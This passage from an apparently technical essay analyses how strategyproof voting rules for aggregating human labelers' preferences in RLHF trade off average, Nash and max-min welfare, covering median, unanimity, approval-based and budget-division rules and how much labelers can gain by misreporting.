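The same even split gives the lower bound for Nash welfare. Suppose the rule chooses 0 or less, the positive half have weights of 1, and the others are almost indifferent. Formal answers would give half the labelers 1 and the other half about 1/2, for a geometric mean of 0.71. The rule reaches at most 1/2, so the ratio is at least √2. A rule attains this bound by choosing z so that the worst-case ratios in the two directions, (2/(1 + z))^p and (2/(1 − z))^(1 − p), are equal. The utilitarian rule above is almost as good, since its ratio for the geometric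 mean never exceeds 1.415.

The next table compares the worst cases of four strategyproof rules over any number of labelers. For the random-labeler rule, z is 2p − 1. The majority rule takes the sign of the median weight and chooses the extreme on that side.

| Rule | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Best utilitarian rule | 1.50 | 1.41 | unlimited |
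| Random labeler | 1.52 | 1.44 | unlimited |
| Majority | 3 | unlimited | unlimited |

The majority rule does worst because it ignores how close the vote was. If 51 labelers barely prefer formal answers and 49 strongly prefer casual ones, it always gives formal answers. The 49 get 0, and the average reward is about 0.26, compared with about 0.74 for casual answers. For the random-labeler rule and the best utilitarian rule, the loss in minimum reward becomes unlimited only as the group grows. With a hundred labelers and one strong dissenter, the minimum reward is 50 times lower than it could be under the random-labeler rule and about 26 times lower under the best utilitarian rule.

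The good result for max-min welfare depends on everyone being equally well off at z = 0. If we instead count each labeler's worst outcome as 0, a labeler with a small weight is badly off under every policy, and choosing the max-min policy requires knowing who she is. The max-min and utilitarian prices then both rise to 2. The Nash price falls to 1, because the Nash policy is then the random-labeler rule, whatever the weights.

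### Why the order reverses

On a line, the median rule loses no utilitarian welfare, partly because the model assumes that all labelers care equally strongly, so that a hundred extra words bother each of them the same amount.

With linear rewards, every labeler's best outcome is at one end or the other, and a rule can use only her report of which end she prefers. Maximizing utilitarian welfare requires the sum of the weights, which depends on how strongly labelers care as well as which end they prefer. With one feature, maximizing max-min welfare doesn't require knowing how strongly they care, because z = 0 is the best choice whenever there is a labeler on each side, however weak their preferences. With ideal points, maximizing max-min welfare requires the exact positions of the two extreme labelers, who have reason to exaggerate. When the policy can vary its answers, a lottery brings the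 max-min price on a line down to 1, so the larger change is in the utilitarian price.

Differences in strength raise the price only when people also disagree about direction. If everyone wants more formal answers, some strongly and some weakly, all three objectives choose formal answers and the price is 1. In the human choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, people differed mostly in how strongly they felt about kidney allocation and food donations, but they disagreed about direction on trolley problems and language-model answers. The average majority margin, meaning the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, measures how much people agree on direction. Across the four datasets, the random-labeler rule lost less welfare where the margin was higher. Similarly, in the one-feature model with a margin of m, the worst-case ratio of the best utilitarian rule is 1 + (1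 − m²)/2, which falls from 1.5 at an even split to 1 when all agree.

### Several features

Now let there be several features, such as formality, length and humour. The policy chooses a value between −1 and 1 for each, and a labeler's reward is

(1 + t_1 × z_1 + … + t_d × z_d) / 2,

where the sizes of her weights add up to at most 1, so that the reward stays between 0 and 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the attainable feature values fill a box, so the policy can set each feature without affecting the others. They take the median of the labelers' weights on each feature and train the policy that is best for those medians. In a box, that policy sets each feature to one extreme or the other, according to the sign of its median weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

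They prove that it is exactly strategyproof when the developer knows the reported weights. On any one feature, a labeler can't manipulate the median for the same reason as on a line of ideal points. Because the box separates the features, she can't gain on one feature by lying about another either. (If the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, an error can flip the sign of a median, and the guarantee becomes approximate.)

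The box matters. Suppose a model can be more thorough only by being less brief, to the same degree, so the policy chooses a single number x and the two features are x and −x. Three labelers have these weights:

| | Thoroughness | Brevity | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | thorough |
| Labeler 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | brief |
| Labeler 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | thorough |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | brief |

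With these medians, the policy gives brief answers. If labeler 1 reports weights of 1 and −1, the medians become 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy switches to thorough answers. This raises her reward from 0.45 to 0.55.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the attainable set is a zonotope, a shape built by adding up line segments, one for each question the model will face. This shape generally isn't a box, because a segment points along an axis only if the two answers to that question differ in a single feature. It is a box for a policy that settles many separate yes-or-no questions, where the features are the answers themselves and the model can answer each question independently.

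Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that their method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median weight being close to the average in a large group. That holds when weights are spread symmetrically, but the paper assumes only that their distribution has no heavy tails. Suppose 60 percent of labelers have a weight of 0.01 on the only feature and 40 percent have −1. The average is about −0.39 and the median is 0.01, however many labelers there are. The rule then achieves an average reward of 0.30 when 0.70 was available.

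With more than one feature, majority voting can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The earlier example of three labelers and three yes-or-no questions fits this model: each labeler got 0.02 from the majority vote when 0.98 was available. The feature-by-feature unanimity rule sets a feature to an extreme only if everybody wants that extreme, and otherwise sets it to 0. It would have given each of them 1/2. It guarantees every labeler at least 1/2 because it never sets a feature to the extreme she opposes. No policy can give anyone more than 1, so the price is at most 2 for all three objectives.

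### Trading across features

Max-min welfare has a price of 1 with one feature but not with two. Suppose labeler 1 strongly prefers formal answers and slightly prefers short ones, while labeler 2 strongly prefers long answers and slightly prefers casual ones.

| | Weight on formality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

If the policy gives long, formal answers, each labeler gets 0.99, because each gives way on a feature they hardly care about and gets their way on one they care about a great deal. The unanimity rule sets both features to 0 because the labelers disagree on both, so each gets 1/2. The ratio of 0.99 to 1/2 is 1.98, and it is the same for the average, the geometric mean and the minimum.

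A developer who computes the max-min policy directly from the reports would find this trade, but labeler 1 could then pretend to care equally about both features, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The policy would keep the answers formal and cut the length value from 1 to 0.34 to compensate her. Her true reward would rise only from 0.990 to 0.993, while labeler 2's would fall from 0.99 to 0.66.

Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, studies this problem for committees that vote on several yes-or-no decisions at once. The model is the same, with one decision for each feature. A strategyproof rule can use the relative size of a labeler's weights, for instance that she cares about formality 99 times as much as length, but not their overall size, since doubling all of them doesn't change which policies she prefers. Hortala-Vallve shows that every strategyproof rule is equivalent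 to one that gives each voter a single divisible point to spread over the decisions.

The paper also proves that a strategyproof rule can't use even this information if it is unanimous, meaning it always sets a feature to the extreme that every labeler wants. In a rough version of the argument for two labelers and two features, we can assume that the rule treats the two directions of each feature alike, because averaging a rule with its mirror image preserves the other properties. Labeler 1 wants formality up and length down, and labeler 2 wants the reverse.

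1. Suppose labeler 1 wanted length up as well. Unanimity would settle length, leaving only formality in dispute. By the one-feature argument, formality would then depend only on the signs. Call its value g.
2. If her claim to want length down could raise formality well above g, a labeler who cared almost only about formality would make that claim falsely. So when labeler 1 truly wants length down and cares almost only about formality, its value can't be noticeably above g.
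3. Caring less about formality can't get her more of it, so its value is never above g, whatever her weights.
4. The same reasoning for labeler 2, who wants formality down, shows that its value is never below g. It is therefore always g.

Hortala-Vallve extends this by induction to any number of labelers and decisions, so a unanimous strategyproof rule must decide each feature separately, from the signs alone. Such a rule makes the same choice for our two labelers as for two others with the same signs who would gain from the opposite trade, to short, casual answers. Whatever that choice is, one of the two pairs gets an average reward of at most 1/2, when almost 1 was available. With an even number of labelers and at least two features, the price for unanimous rules is therefore exactly 2 for all three objectives.

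The theorem also implies that no strategyproof rule can achieve a price of 1 for max-min welfare. If every labeler wants a feature raised, raising it also helps the worst-off labeler, so a rule that always chose the max-min policy would be unanimous.

### Is there a better rule?

Hortala-Vallve describes a strategyproof rule that uses relative strength but gives up unanimity. The developer scales each labeler's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averages the scaled weights over the labelers to get z. Each labeler in effect chooses a direction, and her choice moves the policy a fixed distance that way. The direction of her true weights helps her most, so she has no reason to lie. In the trading example, both features end up at about 0.49 and each labeler gets 0.74 instead of 1/2.

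The rule does worse in other cases. The table shows the reward of the worst-off labeler in three cases: the trade, two labelers who both put a weight of 0.5 on each feature, and a group of 100 labelers with full-size weights, of whom 99 want formal answers and one wants casual ones.

| | Trade | Agreement | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Feature-by-feature unanimity | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
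| Random labeler | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Relative strength | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The relative-strength rule never leaves anyone below 1/2 when there are two labelers, but with many, a lone dissenter gets almost nothing, as under the random-labeler rule. The rule also loses welfare when labelers agree, and the loss grows with the number of features. If every labeler cares equally about ten features and wants all of them raised, each feature reaches only 0.32 and every labeler gets 0.66 instead of 1.

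Hortala-Vallve doesn't compute the lowest price that a rule without unanimity can guarantee, so for larger groups it remains unclear whether any strategyproof rule improves on 2 for max-min welfare. Rules with unanimity might also do better if a developer could rule out some combinations of weights in advance. Hortala-Vallve (2009), *Inefficiencies on linking decisions*, the journal version of the paper, states the impossibility for unrestricted preferences, so it might not apply in that case. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar point about their own setting, where labelers' views on many questions all follow from a few feature weights, and this narrower range of preferences allows more strategyproof rules than the classical theorems do.

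A developer who knows the distribution of how strongly people feel can capture more of the gains from trade by accepting a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) considers many independent copies of the same decision and requires each person's reports to match the known distribution of preferences. If people feel strongly about a fifth of all questions on average, each person must claim strong feelings on exactly a fifth of them. Her best strategy is to make those claims on the questions she cares about most, and the welfare lost to incentives shrinks as the number of decisions grows. But a labeler who feels strongly about half the questions has to misreport some of them, and if the developer has the distribution wrong, nearly everyone has to misreport.

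## When labelers only approve or reject answers, which objectives can be met truthfully?

With linear rewards, the utilitarian price is above 1 because a strategyproof rule can't trust what labelers say about how strongly they care. Many chat products ask only for a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Suppose each labeler approves at least one possible answer to a prompt and rejects the others, with an approved answer worth 1 to her and a rejected one worth 0. Her reward is then the probability that the shared policy gives an answer she approves.

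The assumption gives everybody the same unit and the same zero point, which comparisons can't supply. With it, a strategyproof rule can always maximise the average reward, but no strategyproof rule can always maximise Nash or max-min welfare.

Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong introduced this model in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2005). In *Fair mixing* (2017), Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin treat the policy as any mixture of outcomes that a group has to share. The probabilities can be shares of time or money, for example when a club divides its weekly meetings between time slots and each member can attend only some of them.

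### The most-approved answer

A policy's average reward is the sum, over all answers, of the answer's probability times the share of labelers who approve it. The average is highest when the policy always gives the answer with the most approvals.

The most-approved-answer rule is also strategyproof. Let x be the winner when everyone is honest, with ties broken by a fixed order. A labeler who approves x already gets utility 1. A labeler who rejects x can gain only if some answer y that she approves wins instead. But her honest report already approves y and rejects x, so no false report can raise y's count or lower x's. The utilitarian price of strategyproofness is therefore 1.

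The rule can leave a minority with nothing, though. If 51 labelers approve only a and 49 approve only b, it always gives a. An even mix of a and b would give everyone 1/2, so the rule's ratio is unbounded for both max-min and Nash welfare.

### Efficient, strategyproof and fair to everyone

A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for some labeler and worse for nobody. Bogomolnaia and her coauthors showed that no strategyproof rule can always be efficient and guarantee each of k labelers a reward of at least 1/k. *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) strengthened the result by showing that the conflict remains even if the rule guarantees only a positive share, meaning that everybody's reward is above 0. In a talk with the same title, Brandt puts the threshold at four answers and six labelers.

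The theorem rules out a price of 1 for Nash welfare. A Nash policy gives everyone a positive share, because a single reward of 0 would make the product 0. It is also efficient, because raising one reward without lowering another would raise the product. A strategyproof rule that always chose a Nash policy would have all three properties, which is impossible.

Max-min welfare needs a separate argument, because a policy can maximise the lowest reward while giving other labelers less than it could. In an example from Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, labeler 1 approves a and b, labeler 2 approves only b, and labeler 3 approves only c. The only max-min policy gives b and c half the time each, so labeler 1 gets 1/2. If she claims to approve only a, the only max-min policy gives each answer a third of the time. She then gets 2/3, because she also approves b, which the policy must still give for labeler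 2. So no strategyproof rule can always choose a max-min policy.

### How large is the max-min price?

None of these papers gives the price of strategyproofness for max-min or Nash welfare under approval rewards. For max-min, a short argument shows the price grows with the number of labelers. Suppose 100 labelers are split into ten groups of ten. All members of a group approve the same ten answers, which no other group approves.

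1. The ten groups' answers don't overlap, so under any rule at least one group gets an answer it approves no more than 1/10 of the time.
2. Now let the members of that group switch, one at a time, to approving a single answer each, all different. The total probability of the group's ten answers can't rise at any switch. If it did, a member who approved all ten could gain by making the same report falsely.
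3. After the last switch, the group's ten answers still share a probability of at most 1/10, so one member gets at most 1/100.
4. The max-min policy would now give equal probability to those ten answers and to one answer for each of the other nine groups. Everybody would get 1/19.

The ratio is at least 100/19, or about 5.3. With g groups of s labelers it is gs/(g + s − 1). For k labelers in √k groups of √k, this comes to

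k / (2√k − 1),

which is a little more than half the square root of k.

The random-labeler rule guarantees each labeler at least 1/k, so the price of strategyproofness is at most k. If there are only m possible answers, the price is also at most m, because ignoring the reports and drawing an answer at random gives every labeler at least 1/m.

The same argument doesn't work for Nash welfare. The Nash policy gives a separate group of ten labelers out of 100 a tenth of the probability whether or not its members agree, so the group's total doesn't need to rise when they disagree. The Nash price is above 1 when there are enough labelers and answers for the theorem to apply, and it is at most k, but these results don't determine its exact value.

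### Letting each labeler direct a share

The random-labeler rule is hard to apply here because a labeler who approves several answers has no single favourite. Suppose half the labelers approve {a, c} and the other half approve {b, c}. A policy that always gave c would fully satisfy everyone. But if the first half names a and the second half names b, those two answers each get probability 1/2, and every labeler's reward is 1/2. If labelers instead choose at random between the answers they approve, each labeler's reward rises only to 3/4.

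The conditional utilitarian rule solves this by using the other reports to break ties. Each labeler controls 1/k of the probability, which the rule assigns to the answer with the most approvals among those she approves, splitting it evenly if several tie. In the example, c has everyone's approval and a and b have half each, so every share goes to c and every reward is 1. With 51 labelers who approve only a and 49 who approve only b, the rule returns b 49 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the answer with the most approvals would never return b.

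This rule is strategyproof because every share works like one of the two rules already described. A labeler's honest report sends her own share to an answer she approves, which is the best she can do with it. Each other labeler's share follows the most-approved-answer rule on a shorter list, where she can't get a better outcome by misreporting. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin also show that a group of labelers with identical approvals always gets a reward at least equal to its fraction of the population.

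By the impossibility theorem, the rule must sometimes be inefficient. The smallest example has five labelers. The rule picks a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, while a better mix picks a with probability 0.3 and d with probability 0.7. The table shows the labelers' rewards under both.

| Labeler | Approves | Conditional utilitarian rule | Better mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, d | 0.7 | 0.7 |
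| 2 | d | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | a, b | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | a, c | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | b, d | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rule splits labeler 3's share between a and b, and labeler 4's between a and c, because these answers have two approvals each. Moving the probability of b and c to a and d would help labeler 2 without hurting anyone. The rule is always efficient when there are at most four labelers or at most three answers.

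Larger groups can lose much more. Take 1,000 labelers, of whom 100 approve an answer a. Each of the other 900 approves one answer that ten of the hundred also approve but nobody else in the 900 does, and ten shared answers that only members of the 900 approve. The first answer has 11 approvals and the shared answers have 10 each, so her share goes to the first. Each of the 900 then gets a reward of 0.001, and each of the hundred gets 0.19. If the policy gave a two thirds of the time and otherwise drew one of the shared answers uniformly at random, the rewards would be about 0.0037 and 0.67, so everyone's reward would more than triple. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that this is close to the worst case. With 1,000 labelers, no policy can multiply everyone's reward by more than about 3.7, and this limit grows roughly as a third of the cube root of the number of labelers.

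That limit applies to gains that everyone shares. If some labelers may lose, the rule can fall further short of the best Nash welfare. Suppose there are 50 labelers on each side, each pet answer pleases 48 of the first 50, and each of the second 50 approves 48 answers that others on her side also like. The rule gives the first 50 labelers 0.98 each and the second 50 0.01 each, for a geometric mean of 0.10. Giving answer a half the time and a shared answer the other half would give everyone about 1/2.

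Random priority, an older alternative, puts the labelers in random order and lets each narrow the list of answers to those she approves, unless that would leave none. It is strategyproof and gives groups the same guarantee, but its total reward is never higher than the conditional utilitarian rule's. Computing its exact probabilities is impractical for large groups. In simulations with up to 20 labelers, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin found that the conditional utilitarian rule had slightly but consistently higher average welfare than random priority, the Nash policy or the egalitarian policy.

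All these guarantees depend on labelers being indifferent between the answers they approve. Suppose half of 100 labelers approve {a, c} and the other half approve {b, c}, but each labeler values c at 0.6, her other approved answer at 1 and the answer she rejects at 0. If they all approve both of their answers, the conditional utilitarian rule always gives c and everyone gets 0.6. A labeler who withholds her approval of c moves her 1% share of the probability to her favourite and raises her reward to 0.604. If everyone does this, the policy gives a and b half the time each, and everyone gets 0.5. Labelers act on how strongly they prefer an answer, even though a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show this to the developer.

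### How much can a labeler gain by lying?

A developer could instead keep the exact Nash or max-min policy and accept that labelers may lie. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measure the possible gain from lying by a rule's incentive ratio, the largest factor by which any labeler can multiply her reward by misreporting. A strategyproof rule has an incentive ratio of 1.

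They illustrate it with seven labelers. Two approve only a, three approve a and b, the sixth approves b and c, and the seventh approves only c. Suppose the sixth labeler reports only b. The table gives her true reward under four rules. The egalitarian rule here is max-min and breaks ties in favour of the second worst-off labeler, then the third, and so on.

| Rule | Honest report | Hiding her approval of c |
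|---|---|---|
| Most-approved answer | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Egalitarian | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When the sixth labeler is honest, the egalitarian rule gives a and c half the time each. When she claims to approve only b, it must give each of the three answers a third of the time. She still benefits from c, because the seventh labeler's approval keeps it among the answers given. Everyone else gets an answer they approve a third of the time instead of half, except the three who approve both a and b, who gain. The sixth labeler is free-riding by withholding approval from an answer that others will support anyway and using her influence to add another. Understating one's rewards to a trained max-min policy works on the same principle.

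Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that labelers would gain nothing by misreporting under the egalitarian rule if the developer could keep them from enjoying answers they claim to reject. A club can do this by turning people away from meetings they said they couldn't attend. With exclusion, the sixth labeler in the example would get only the 1/3 from b and would do better to be honest. But everyone gets the same answers from a shared policy, so the developer can't exclude anybody. Under the Nash policy, labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting even with exclusion, though the examples that prove this are complicated. One has 860 labelers, and another, found by computer, has 36.

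Without exclusion, the order of the two rules is reversed. The egalitarian rule's incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of answers, m, and lies between about m/2 and m. The Nash policy's incentive ratio is 2, but only as a limit that large groups approach. With any fixed number of labelers, the best lie gains a factor of less than 2. The proof has three steps:

1. Let p be the Nash policy when everyone is honest, and let q be any other policy. Divide each labeler's reward under q by her reward under p. These k ratios add up to at most k, because otherwise moving slightly from p towards q would raise the product of the rewards.
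2. Let q be the policy that results when one labeler lies. By a similar calculation, her presence can lower the product of the other labelers' rewards by at most a factor of e, about 2.72, whatever she reports. The product of the other k − 1 ratios is therefore at least 1/e.
3. Numbers with a product that large must have a sum above k − 2. That leaves less than 2 for the liar's own ratio.

The proof also works without approvals, as long as rewards are never negative and mixing two policies gives each labeler at least the same mix of her rewards from the two. Expected rewards in RLHF meet these conditions once each labeler has a zero point. No coalition can more than double the reward of every member by lying.

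A six-labeler example shows how a labeler's gain from misreporting can come near the limit. Labelers 1, 2 and 3 all approve an answer w, and each also approves a different pair of the answers y1, y2 and y3. Labeler 4 approves x and all three y answers, and labelers 5 and 6 approve only x. The Nash policy gives w and x half the time each, so everyone gets 1/2. If labeler 4 hides her approval of x, the policy gives x a third of the time and each of the other four answers a sixth. Her reward rises to 5/6, while the rewards of labelers 5 and 6 fall to 1/3. Larger versions of the example bring her gain arbitrarily close to a factor of 2.

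The same construction applies to every objective that sums a strictly concave function of the labelers' rewards, including every power α below 1 in the family of welfare objectives from Zhong and colleagues. The incentive ratio is 1 for a utilitarian policy (α = 1) but at least 2 at α = 0.999, so moving the objective closer to the average doesn't gradually remove the worst-case incentive to lie.

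Some compromise rules have much larger ratios. In the maximum payment rule, each labeler again controls 1/k of the probability. The most-approved answer takes the shares of everyone who approves it, those labelers drop out, and the rule repeats this with the rest. Suppose 47 labelers approve only a, 3 approve a and b, 48 approve b and c, and 2 approve only c. Answer b wins the first round with 51 approvals and takes the shares of the 48 who also approve c, so c gets a probability of just 0.02. Now suppose one of the two who approve only c falsely approves a as well. Answers a and b tie at 51, and if the rule breaks the tie in favour of a, the 48 who approve b and c remain for the next round. Their shares go to c, along with the share of the other labeler who approves only c. This raises c's probability to 0.49, so the false approval multiplies the labeler's reward by more than 24.

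The fair utilitarian rule is a related rule that gives the remaining labelers' votes more weight after each round. Its incentive ratio also grows in proportion to the number of labelers. But the gain from lying can be much smaller in typical cases than in the worst case. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen generated 1,000 sets of approvals from each of three random models, with 100 labelers and 10 answers, and found the most profitable lie in each set. The table shows the range of results across the three models.

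| Rule | Sets with a profitable lie | Average factor gained by the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 1.11 to 1.18 |
| Egalitarian | 97 to 100% | 1.73 to 1.74 |
| Fair utilitarian | 70 to 92% | 1.10 to 1.17 |
| Maximum payment | 89 to 99% | 1.29 to 2.52 |

Under the Nash policy, some labeler could nearly always gain by lying, but the gain was seldom large. The egalitarian rule allowed gains of about 74 percent, mostly through free-riding. These figures are for a liar who knows everyone else's approvals, which a real labeler would not. They also measure one labeler's gain, not the welfare lost when many labelers lie at once, so an incentive ratio of 2 doesn't imply a Nash price of 2.

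### When labelers want a mixture

A labeler may want a mix of answers, such as formal ones 70 percent of the time and casual ones 30 percent. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for public budgets, where each person reports an ideal division of the money. A labeler's reward is the overlap between her ideal and the policy, which is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two shares. If the policy gives formal and casual answers equally often, her reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The overlap equals 1 minus half the l1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the shares.

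As with approvals, a strategyproof rule can maximise the average, so the utilitarian price is again 1. It resembles Moulin's median with fixed votes, applied to each answer separately. The medians might not add up to 1, so the rule starts with all the fixed votes at 0 and raises them one after another until the medians do. The rule can also leave a minority with nothing.

Cembrano and colleagues therefore ask what must be given up to add a modest guarantee. If each labeler wants only their own favorite answer, all the time, then each answer must get a probability equal to its share of supporters. For such labelers, this is also the Nash policy. Their rule, UtilProp, provides the guarantee by stopping the fixed votes at evenly spaced points instead of letting each one rise to 1, and it remains strategyproof.

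Suppose 10 of 100 labelers want only answer a, and the other 90 each want a different answer. The proportional policy gives a 10 percent of the time and every other answer 1 percent, for a total reward of 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Always giving a would yield 10, so the ratio is 100/19, or about 5.3. In general, UtilProp's ratio for average welfare is at most k/(2√k − 1), which is of order √k. The lower bound on the max-min price under approvals has the same formula, but here the formula measures a loss of average welfare.

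The proportional guarantee causes this loss, not strategyproofness, because every rule that gives the guarantee must choose the same policy in the example, whether or not labelers could manipulate the rule elsewhere. No rule with the guarantee has a smaller worst-case loss than UtilProp. Among the known strategyproof rules with the guarantee, UtilProp also has the highest average welfare for every set of reports. A similar loss occurs with approval rewards. Cembrano and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron that guaranteeing each labeler a reward of 1/k can reduce average welfare by a factor of at least √m/2 when there are m answers. This result applies to the conditional utilitarian rule, which gives that guarantee.

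Stronger guarantees conflict with honesty. A developer could require that the policy divide into equal shares, one for each labeler, with no part of a labeler's share going to an answer that the policy gives more often than she wants. Suppose two labelers have ideals (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over three answers. A rule that meets this requirement and treats all answers alike must choose (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives labeler 1 a reward of 2/3. If she instead reports (5/12, 7/24, 7/24), the rule must choose exactly that, and her true reward rises to 17/24, or about 0.71.
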